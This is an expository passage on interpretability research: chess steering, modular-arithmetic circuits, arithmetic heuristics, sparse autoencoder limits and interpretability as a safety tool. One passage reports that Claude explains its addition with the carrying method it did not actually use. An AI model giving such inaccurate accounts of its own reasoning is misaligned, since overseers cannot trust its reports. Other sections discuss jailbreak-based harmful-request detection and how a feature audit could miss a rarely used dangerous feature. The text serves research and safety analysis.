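To test whether the preference caused the losses, the researchers steered the network against it. They calculated how a small change in each activation would affect the final preference for a concept, then averaged the results over many positions and all 64 squares to get one direction for each concept at each layer. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations on every square.

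The best setting reduced layer 13's emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers chose this setting without using the forgotten puzzles, and it recovered 71.7% of them, excluding a few that were also in the general set. Random directions did much worse.

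This is good evidence that weakening whatever favours safe moves often restores the solution. It doesn't show whether safety is a variable in the network, because the researchers derived the direction from the behaviour they wanted to change. We could derive a direction the same way for a preference for moves to light squares. If the calculation gave one, a small enough step along it would change that preference on average, even if the network had no concept of light squares.

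Such a direction can also combine separate mechanisms, as the direction for material at risk did in machine 4. If one late neuron lowered the score of queen sacrifices and another lowered the score of rook sacrifices, steering along the averaged direction could weaken both effects, even though the network didn't represent safety in general.

Steering does more than restore lost solutions, because it solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved at any layer. It might also work simply by making captures, checks and sacrifices more attractive, since 98.3% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with one of these. Sandmann and colleagues examined this possibility and found that concepts which distinguish such moves more sharply do tend to steer better. But all four of their safety concepts worked better than this tendency predicts, although the safety of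 the player's own king did so only slightly.

Some evidence points towards a shared variable. Steering at layer 2 to favour moves that expose the opponent's king worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. The layer 2 steering recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the rankings at the intermediate layers changed little, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. A variable for caution or aggression, set early and used by the last layer, would produce this pattern. But an artificial change made early can also persist in the residual stream and affect the last layer without matching a variable that the network normally uses.

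Leela might explicitly represent threats to its king while its preference for avoiding them exists only in the weights of a late layer, like the rule in machine 3. For the preference to be explicit too, the network would need a state that stood for how cautious to be, and later layers would have to use that state to determine how cautiously to play.

Sandmann and colleagues don't claim to have found such a state. They used Stockfish's formulas because they didn't know how the network represents safety, and they list the lack of a precise mechanism among their work's limits. Researchers could search for such a state by looking for a direction that tracks how cautiously the network plays across positions, then checking whether the final layer uses it when no one is steering the network. Until someone does this, I think the preference is better described as a disposition.

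## General procedures or many special cases in other networks

Leela's preference for safe moves might come from one shared variable, or from many small mechanisms that each make one kind of sacrifice less likely. Nobody has settled this for chess, but researchers have analyzed the inner workings of several networks that do simpler tasks, and we can apply the common-cause test to each. Machine 3 passed this test for endangered pieces with its single hidden unit, and machine 4 failed it with a separate unit for each piece value.

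### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually answered almost all of the other pairs correctly too, which would have been impossible using only a table with one entry for each training pair.

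A clock adds in a similar way, except that it starts again after 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The total of 390 degrees is the same as 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network also places each number on a circle. It represents $a$ by the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is the angle for one unit, and finds the point for the sum with two identities from trigonometry:

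$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

On the clock, 10 has the coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of 1 o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

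This score is just a weighted sum of the two coordinates the network has computed, and it is highest when $c$ is the right answer. But the neighbouring answers score nearly as high. On the clock, the right answer, 1, gets a score of 1, while 0 and 2 both get 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours score more than 0.998, so a little noise could produce a mistake.

The network avoids this by using five circles with different step sizes. Suppose the clock had a second dial, on which each unit moved the hand by 150 degrees instead of 30. On that dial, the answers 0 and 2 each score −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives the right answer a score of 2, its neighbours 0, and every other wrong answer at most 1.

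If this account is right, the network's output should depend on only ten directions in the last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each dial. Nanda and colleagues found that this was almost exactly true. The cosines and sines of the sum explained 93–98% of the variation in the values along these directions. When the researchers kept only the ten directions, the network's loss (a measure of its error) halved. When they removed only these directions, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

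The network passes the common-cause test for addition because every dial contributes to every sum. It also explicitly represents the sum's position on each dial, since the output weights use that position to score the answers. But no activation stands for the trigonometric identities or for the rule that the network should add the numbers; as in machine 3, the rule is in the weights.

At first the network memorised its training pairs, and removing the five dials' contribution to the output did little harm to its answers. Over the next 8,000 passes through the training data, its answers to these pairs stayed just as good but came to depend more and more on the dials. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, while the network was losing what remained of the memorised solution. So the network gave the same answers to the training pairs at both points in training, although they came from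 separate memories at first and a common cause later.

### Several procedures for one task

Networks trained on modular addition don't always learn the clock procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found another procedure, which they called "pizza" because it works inside the circle rather than on its edge.

The network takes the midpoint between the points for the two numbers. On a clock, the midpoint for 10 and 3 lies 15 degrees round from the starting line. The midpoint for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, lies at 195 degrees, in exactly the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The score for an answer $c$ is then approximately

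$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. 3 and 9 have their midpoint at the centre, as do 2 and 8, so this procedure can't tell the two pairs apart, although their sums differ.

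Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so one circle can help with sums that another gets wrong. A single circle is therefore a common cause for many sums but not all. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

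Which procedure a network learned depended on its design. The clock procedure has to multiply its inputs together, which the attention mechanism makes easy. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which a ReLU layer can compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use, and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as they allowed more of it. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. Many networks used neither procedure. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only about a third placed the numbers on circles, as both procedures require. The rest arranged them on lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

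*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for what networks' solutions to modular addition have in common at a more abstract level. Even if one abstract description fits them all, the common-cause test still applies to each network separately, because two networks can share a description and break in different ways.

A mechanism can also look like a mass of special cases only because researchers have described it badly. In earlier work, networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need every possible frequency, unlike networks that learned to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analyzing the networks with waves that suit addition. With waves that suit multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the analysis shows that the network multiplies by adding.

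Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3.

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we write them as 3^4 and 3^5 and add the exponents to get 9. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3^9 is equivalent to 3^3, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The network can use a clock if we arrange the numbers by exponent, but the same network looks chaotic if we leave them in their usual order. Failing to find a common cause is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. Similarly, the failure to read black and white discs from the Othello network was weak evidence that it had no linear representation of the board.

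### Rules for a board

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The discs in between then change colour. This rule is the same for every square and direction, so a programmer can write it once and loop over the board.

The Othello network receives only a list of moves and has to predict which moves are legal next. The probes for "mine" and "yours" showed that it represents the board explicitly. In 2024, researchers studying how the network works out the board found evidence of many independent rules, each applying to a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that B4 changes colour if the last move was on A4, B4 belongs to the opponent and C4 belongs to the player who has just moved. The same pattern one row down would need another rule with its own weights.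 The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of rules like these, though they couldn't rule out a compact general algorithm alongside them.

If they are right, the network fails the common-cause test for the rule about changing colours, because damage to one of its small rules should cause errors on only a few squares. But the network represents the results of all these rules in the same format. The state of B4, for example, is a single variable that later layers can use to find legal moves, whichever rule produced it. This arrangement makes sense because the network's input is a list of moves, not a picture of the board, so nothing makes it use the same weights for different squares. It also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't loop.

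In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) as evidence that networks that play Sokoban plan. Researchers can read a planned route from the activations and alter it, and the network then acts on the altered plan. The plan is therefore explicit, like the rhyming word in Claude and the third move in Leela. The networks are also convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every square. Whatever extends a plan by one step in one corner of the puzzle must do the same in the others. The common cause across squares therefore comes from the architecture, whereas the Othello network would have had to learn it.

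### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn a good deal of arithmetic from ordinary text, though they aren't built for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a general algorithm or memorising individual problems.

They first looked for the parts of the main model, Llama3-8B, that matter for arithmetic. The circuit they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. In the circuit's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good results. Many of these neurons responded to patterns that a person could recognise. For instance, one was active on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers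 in that range.

A few crude neurons could together pick out one number. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every answer that ends in 8, and a third adds a point to every answer from 140 to 165. Then 158 gets three points and no other answer gets more than two. The model gives the right answer even though none of these neurons has computed it.

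Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of heuristics by looking at examples, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one of them. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron and the prompts the heuristic covered overlapped by more than 60%, so the neurons fit their heuristics only loosely. The researchers accept that their categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

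The 96% figure is for the whole circuit, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's arithmetic the heuristics explain. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. For each problem, they also chose neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to it and removed those. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

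So each heuristic is a common cause for a limited set of problems, and each problem depends on several heuristics. Evans's speaker who had learned 100 sentences separately would lose one sentence at a time. If this model lost a heuristic, it would become less reliable over a whole region of problems, but might still get many of them right. The model's mistakes also fit the idea that the heuristics combine like votes. Problems it got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

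### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied nearly the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and argued that all three add with a form of the clock procedure.

They found that the models represent a number $a$ partly by its size, along a line, and partly by its position on circles that repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 units:

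$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

On the circle for 10, the number 36 is at the same point as 6, 16 and 26, so this circle encodes the last digit. The researchers call the whole structure a helix, because a line and a circle together make one. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. But a neuron that reads both of the circle's coordinates can pick out a last digit in one step, as with the weekday circle, so the helix makes the digit explicit.

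To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted activations for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. They did this with the original activations and with two nine-component approximations, one based on the helix and the other on the nine directions along which the activations varied most.

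| Task | Original activations | Nine general directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix preserved most of the information the model uses, and removing it did about as much harm as removing all the activations for that number. The helix is therefore a common cause across addition problems. It also contributes to the other tasks, but on three of them it did worse than the general directions, so the model probably uses additional structure for those three. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that the operations share only some of their important neurons, with about 45% of those for each operation unique to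 it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. At some layers, a nine-component helix for the sum described the activations better than 27 general directions.

The models could have added the numbers using the line alone, without trigonometry. Preliminary tests suggested that this would be considerably less accurate in GPT-J, because the position on the line is noisy. The circle for 10 helps much as writing numbers in digits helps a person who would otherwise use a slide rule.

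### Where the two accounts overlap

Much of the disagreement disappears when we look at what a single late neuron does. Suppose the activations contain the position of the sum $s$ on the circle for 10, and a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} - 0.9\right).$$

This is positive when $s$ ends in 5 and zero otherwise, because the cosine is only 0.81 even for sums that end in 4 or 6. The neuron can be correctly described either as a heuristic for sums ending in 5, based on which problems activate it, or as reading a helix, based on its inputs. A neuron for sums in a certain range could read the line, or the circle for 100, in the same way.

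Nikankin and colleagues mainly describe which problems activate each neuron and which answers it promotes, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the variables that pass between layers. Switching off a heuristic neuron affects only some sums, while removing the helix affects nearly all of them. We would expect both results if many specialised neurons take a shared variable as input.

The accounts could still conflict over how the model gets from the helices for two numbers to the helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect it uses the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. Layers 14 to 18 might perform a rotation that works for any two numbers. Or many neurons in those layers might each move the result to roughly the right place for some pairs, so that the output looks like a rotation although no part of the model performs one. Kantamneni and Tegmark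 allow that the clock might be one of several methods, and the helix for the sum matters less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

One way to find out would be to switch off small groups of neurons in those layers, one group at a time. If the model has a general procedure, switching off each group should cause small errors across all pairs of numbers. If it has a list, the errors should be concentrated in particular kinds of pairs.

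### How Claude adds, and its own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what part of such a list could look like. When the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, one feature promotes a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call features like this a lookup table. A separate pathway estimates the sum's size.

There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and in 100 of them the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. If one feature handles all of these, damaging it should corrupt the last digit of 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, but not of 36 + 58. The feature is a common cause for those 100 sums but not for addition as a whole, just as machine 4's unit for an endangered queen covered every queen but no other piece. A full table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while memorising every sum separately would take 10,000.

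The table doesn't by itself show that Claude lacks a general procedure. The method children learn at school also relies on memorised sums of single digits, and it is general because it applies the same small table to every column, with a rule for carrying. Claude's circuit uses its table for the last digit and gets the rest from an estimate of the sum. For 36 + 59, an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 together determine 95.

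When someone asks Claude how it got 95, however, it describes the school method, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and we carry the 1. The circuit that produced 95 didn't use that method. Anthropic gives this kind of gap as a reason to look inside a model instead of relying on its explanations. Claude was trained on many explanations of addition, and it can produce one without having used the method described. So the carrying rule is explicit here in the psychologist's sense, because Claude can report it, but not in the sense that matters for the mechanism.

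### What training favours

Small networks trained only on modular addition often learn a general procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found one in a different kind of network, a diffusion model that generates images of the answers. This network also learned periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities, long after it had mastered its training examples.

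In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks changed from memorising to adding only when training included weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, or a similar penalty. Once a network has both solutions, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights, and adding with a few dials needs much smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs. With enough training data, accuracy on new pairs improved together with accuracy on the training pairs, without a long delay.

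Nikankin and colleagues saw no such replacement in Pythia-6.9B. They examined the model at intervals from training step 23,000, when it was first good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. Heuristics were already the main mechanism at step 23,000, and the final set of neurons built up gradually. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned simple strategies early and kept them, but they don't know whether a stronger penalty during training would have changed this.

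Pythia had to learn arithmetic together with everything else in its training text, and a rough answer improves its predictions even when it can't compute the exact one. A heuristic that covers only some problems therefore helps immediately, which may be why heuristics accumulate. These models are small and old by current standards, and they treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Both groups who studied them expect models that process numbers digit by digit might add differently.

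All these networks represent some quantities explicitly, such as the position of a sum on a dial, the owner of an Othello disc or the last digit of a number. They differ in how they compute one quantity from another. The rule can be a calculation that works for every case or only a list of cases, and even a probe that reads the quantities perfectly won't show which it is. This matters when a network is given an input that training didn't cover. A clock network can add a pair of numbers that wasn't in its training data, but a network that relies on a list may get an Othello square wrong if the list has no entry for a pattern on the board.

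## Whether a list of features could describe a whole network

A complete list of the Othello network's features still wouldn't show whether it updates the board with one rule or with hundreds. This counts against sufficiency, the claim that a full list of features explains what a network does. It is also unclear whether anyone could complete such a list, or whether directions represent everything the network uses, a claim called coverage. Most attempts to list a network's features have used sparse autoencoders.

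### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder's sum of directions never exactly matches the original activations, and the difference is the autoencoder's error. Longer lists of features reduce this error, but Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that it levels off above zero.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of this error they could predict with a linear function of the original activations in three language models from Google and Meta. (This is Logan Smith, not the Lewis Smith who raised the chess question.)

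To see why this is informative, suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the autoencoder has a direction only for $h_1$. Its error is always $(0, h_2)$, which is a linear function of the activations. Now suppose the autoencoder also has a direction for $h_2$, but outputs 0 for values below 0.5. Its error in $h_2$ is 0.4 when $h_2$ is 0.4 and 0 when $h_2$ is 0.8, so no linear function gives the error for every value of $h_2$.

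A linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues call the rest the nonlinear error. Autoencoders with longer lists had less linear error, as we would expect if they had learned directions that the shorter lists lacked. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size however long the list was, provided that the number of directions active at once didn't change. If the same is true of even longer lists, lengthening the list will never be enough to remove the nonlinear error in those layers. In some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank a little as the lists got longer.

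The part that the autoencoder misses affects the model's predictions, which got worse when the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that error's size. So the nonlinear error also affects the predictions, which we might not expect if directions captured everything the model used.

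This doesn't show that the model stores anything in a nonlinear format. In the example with two activations, $h_2$ has its own direction, and the nonlinear error arises only because the autoencoder drops small values. Real autoencoders also drop weak directions, since they can use only a few at a time, and the nonlinear error did shrink when they could use more. But a better method of choosing which directions to use reduced the total unexplained variation by 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. New autoencoders trained on each kind of error left about 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, a real but modest difference.

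### Lists of different lengths

If a network had one true list of features, we might expect autoencoders to converge on it once they were large enough. In 2024, Smith thought that stronger versions of the linear representation hypothesis predicted this convergence, but he knew of no evidence for it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 directions. They asked whether any list was unique, complete and atomic. A list is atomic if none of its directions is a combination of simpler ones.

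One test of completeness moved directions from a longer list to a shorter one. If a direction adds new information, the autoencoder with the shorter list should reproduce the activations better once it is added. If the direction overlaps with ones already there, the autoencoder counts the same information twice and does worse. Of the 1,536 directions in the longer list, 657 had no close counterpart in the shorter list of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these directions usually helped the autoencoder reproduce the activations, so the shorter list was incomplete.

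Longer lists also have the opposite problem of merging things that shorter lists keep apart. In Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder with six directions, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active directions to describe a blue square, while an autoencoder with a direction for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few directions at a time, so an autoencoder with enough directions may learn the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

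Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one long list. It described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones, chosen from a list of 2,304. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein broke up into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original direction from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the long list, so many of its directions may contain something that no such combination captures.

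A longer list therefore adds both missing features and combinations of features, so its length doesn't tell us how many variables the network uses. This is a problem for Olah's estimate that a version of Claude had more than a billion features. Gao has pointed out that, at the extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate direction for every piece of data. It would reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

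The earlier proof that two efficient lists can't be almost interchangeable doesn't conflict with these results, because it applies only to lists that describe the activations exactly. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. They are unsure whether a unique, complete and atomic list exists.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a set of negative results in 2025, with Lewis Smith among the lead authors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, these concepts should help with some practical task. The task they chose was detecting whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful.

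The researchers made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding sentence. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmful-looking text in the harmless requests.

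An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one of the autoencoder's directions couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 directions, it did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team had expected the reverse on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But even a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's version of the activations did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information that the probe needed.

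Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. Or it may have no such concept, and the linear probe may work by combining many others. If the second explanation is right, a safety-relevant property that we can read from a direction would not have to be a feature the network uses.

The autoencoder did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without an autoencoder could detect this type of problem about as well. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team moved away from fundamental research on autoencoders, though it kept using them to explore models.

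### Blaming the tool or the hypothesis

Someone who believes in explicit features can reply that these are failures of sparse autoencoders. Samuel Marks, whose team had removed gender features from the professor-and-nurse classifier, similarly told DeepMind that he wouldn't necessarily expect a probe limited to a few features to beat an ordinary one, even if an autoencoder had perfectly broken the activations down into concepts people understand. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoder hadn't found the right concepts.

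Another reader pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' data. A model could have a concept that agrees with "harmful" in 98% of cases, and an autoencoder that found it would still score lower than a probe trained on the researchers' labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a fairer test of the concepts a network uses, since its later layers don't receive the researchers' labels.

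The clearest evidence that sparse autoencoders can fail even when the feature hypothesis is true comes from artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made up 3,200 features and gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, so the data followed the feature hypothesis by construction. They then set up four types of autoencoder with a feature list of the right length and the right number of features to use at a time.

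| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 out of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When some features were rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered almost only the most common features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of the variation while missing nearly all the features.

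This data may be harder than real activations. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, and 20 of them together disturb a reading by about half the strength of a typical feature. That much interference would make it hard for a network to read its features with single neurons. But TopK succeeded on equally common features, so the task was possible, at least in that case.

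Korznikov and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can score well on a real model without learning much. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let its directions move only a little from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily people could interpret their directions, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of changing particular facts in the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

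The result for the version whose directions could move is less damning than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction perpendicular to its starting point. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the condition leaves plenty of room for learning. Still, a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own variables.

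Autoencoders therefore give only weak evidence for or against the idea that a list of features could describe a whole network, because they can miss real features and can score well even when we restrict what they can learn. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that future versions might be more useful.

To tell whether the tool has failed or the hypothesis is false, researchers would first need a tool that reliably recovered known variables, including rare ones, from networks with known mechanisms. They could then apply it to an ordinary language model. If the features it listed stayed the same as the lists grew longer, and the part they missed had no effect on the model, that would be good evidence that a list of features could describe the whole network. There would be good evidence against this if the missing part still mattered and some other format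 predicted the effects of changing it better than directions did, as happened with the small recurrent networks that stored sequences by magnitude.

Even evidence for coverage would leave open how much of a network's competence is tacit and exists only in its weights.

### Breaking up the weights

Smith suggested that circuits might be more fundamental than features, and that features might sometimes be by-products of the circuits' computation. Researchers who take this seriously can look for the parts of a network's mechanism directly in its weights.

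In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method for splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Any one input should need only a few of the components, and each component should be as simple as possible.

Machine 4 has one hidden unit for each piece value, so such a method should divide its weights into five components. Four each contain the weights into and out of one hidden unit, and the fifth passes the value of the captured piece to the output. If a queen captures a defended pawn, the score depends only on the queen's component and the one for captures, so we can set the other three to zero without changing the score. Machine 3 needs only one component for danger to any piece, so this description distinguishes the two machines, which a probe for material at risk can't do.

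The description also includes the queen's value of 9, which a list of activations leaves out because it is a weight in the queen's component. We can therefore find tacit knowledge by looking for the part of the mechanism that contains it, without finding a state that represents it.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues published a more robust version and applied it to somewhat larger but still small networks. The approach also relies on an assumption much like that of sparse autoencoders, that only a few components matter for each input. A network in which thousands of weak mechanisms contribute to every answer might not divide up this way. A method designed to use few components may also merge separate mechanisms, just as autoencoders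 may merge colour and shape.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its mechanism is easy to follow. Barez and colleagues list training with sparse weights among the methods meant to make networks interpretable by design. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular simple task.

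One of the tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining part of the model was a circuit small enough to follow from start to finish. It detected the opening mark, distinguished single marks from double ones, and copied the type to the place where the string had to end. The circuit represents the type of mark explicitly, because it has a state that stands for the type and later parts use that state to choose the closing mark.

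The sparser models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Larger models did better, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits easy to follow beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

These results show that researchers can train a network to be more explicit, but not that ordinary networks already are. Limiting a network's connections strongly favours computing a variable once and storing it for later neurons to share. In the earlier chess example, 20 later neurons depend on whether the king is in check, and computing this separately for each takes about 20 times as many connections as computing it once. That saving matters less in an ordinary network, so the clear circuits in the sparse models may be partly a result of the limit.

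### Safety by listing features

Some researchers have hoped to make AI models safe by finding all their features and checking each one. Smith traces this proposal to *Toy Models of Superposition* and to Olah's 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*. Marks came to think that many people had been excited about sparse autoencoders because they saw them as a step towards it. The argument behind the proposal is roughly this:

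1. If a model can do something dangerous, it has a feature that stands for the danger.
2. The list contains all of the model's features.
3. A person can tell from the meaning of each feature whether it is dangerous.
4. So if nothing on the list is dangerous, the model is safe.

On current evidence, step 2 fails for rare features, where it matters most. The autoencoders in the artificial experiment missed almost all of them, and a dangerous feature could easily be rare. A model might use such a feature only in situations that rarely occur in ordinary text, such as when it has a chance to disable a security system.

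Step 3 has a problem even if the list is complete. A direction for deception might be active when the model reads a novel about a liar, when it warns someone about a fraud, and when it deceives a user. To judge whether the direction is dangerous, we need to know which later parts of the model use it and what they do as a result. Features that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A model that helps someone break into a house may need only features for locks, tools and step-by-step instructions. Both problems follow from the failure of sufficiency, since the list identifies the variables but not how the model uses them.

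### Goals that no feature stands for

Smith's main objection is to step 1. Many animals behave as if their goal were to leave as many descendants as possible. They do this through many separate behaviours, such as eating, hiding and looking for mates, and most of these animals surely have no internal state that stands for the overall goal. A bacterium has no such state, yet it pursues the goal quite effectively. Smith points out that if we refuse to call this representation, we have to admit that a system can pursue a goal without representing it.

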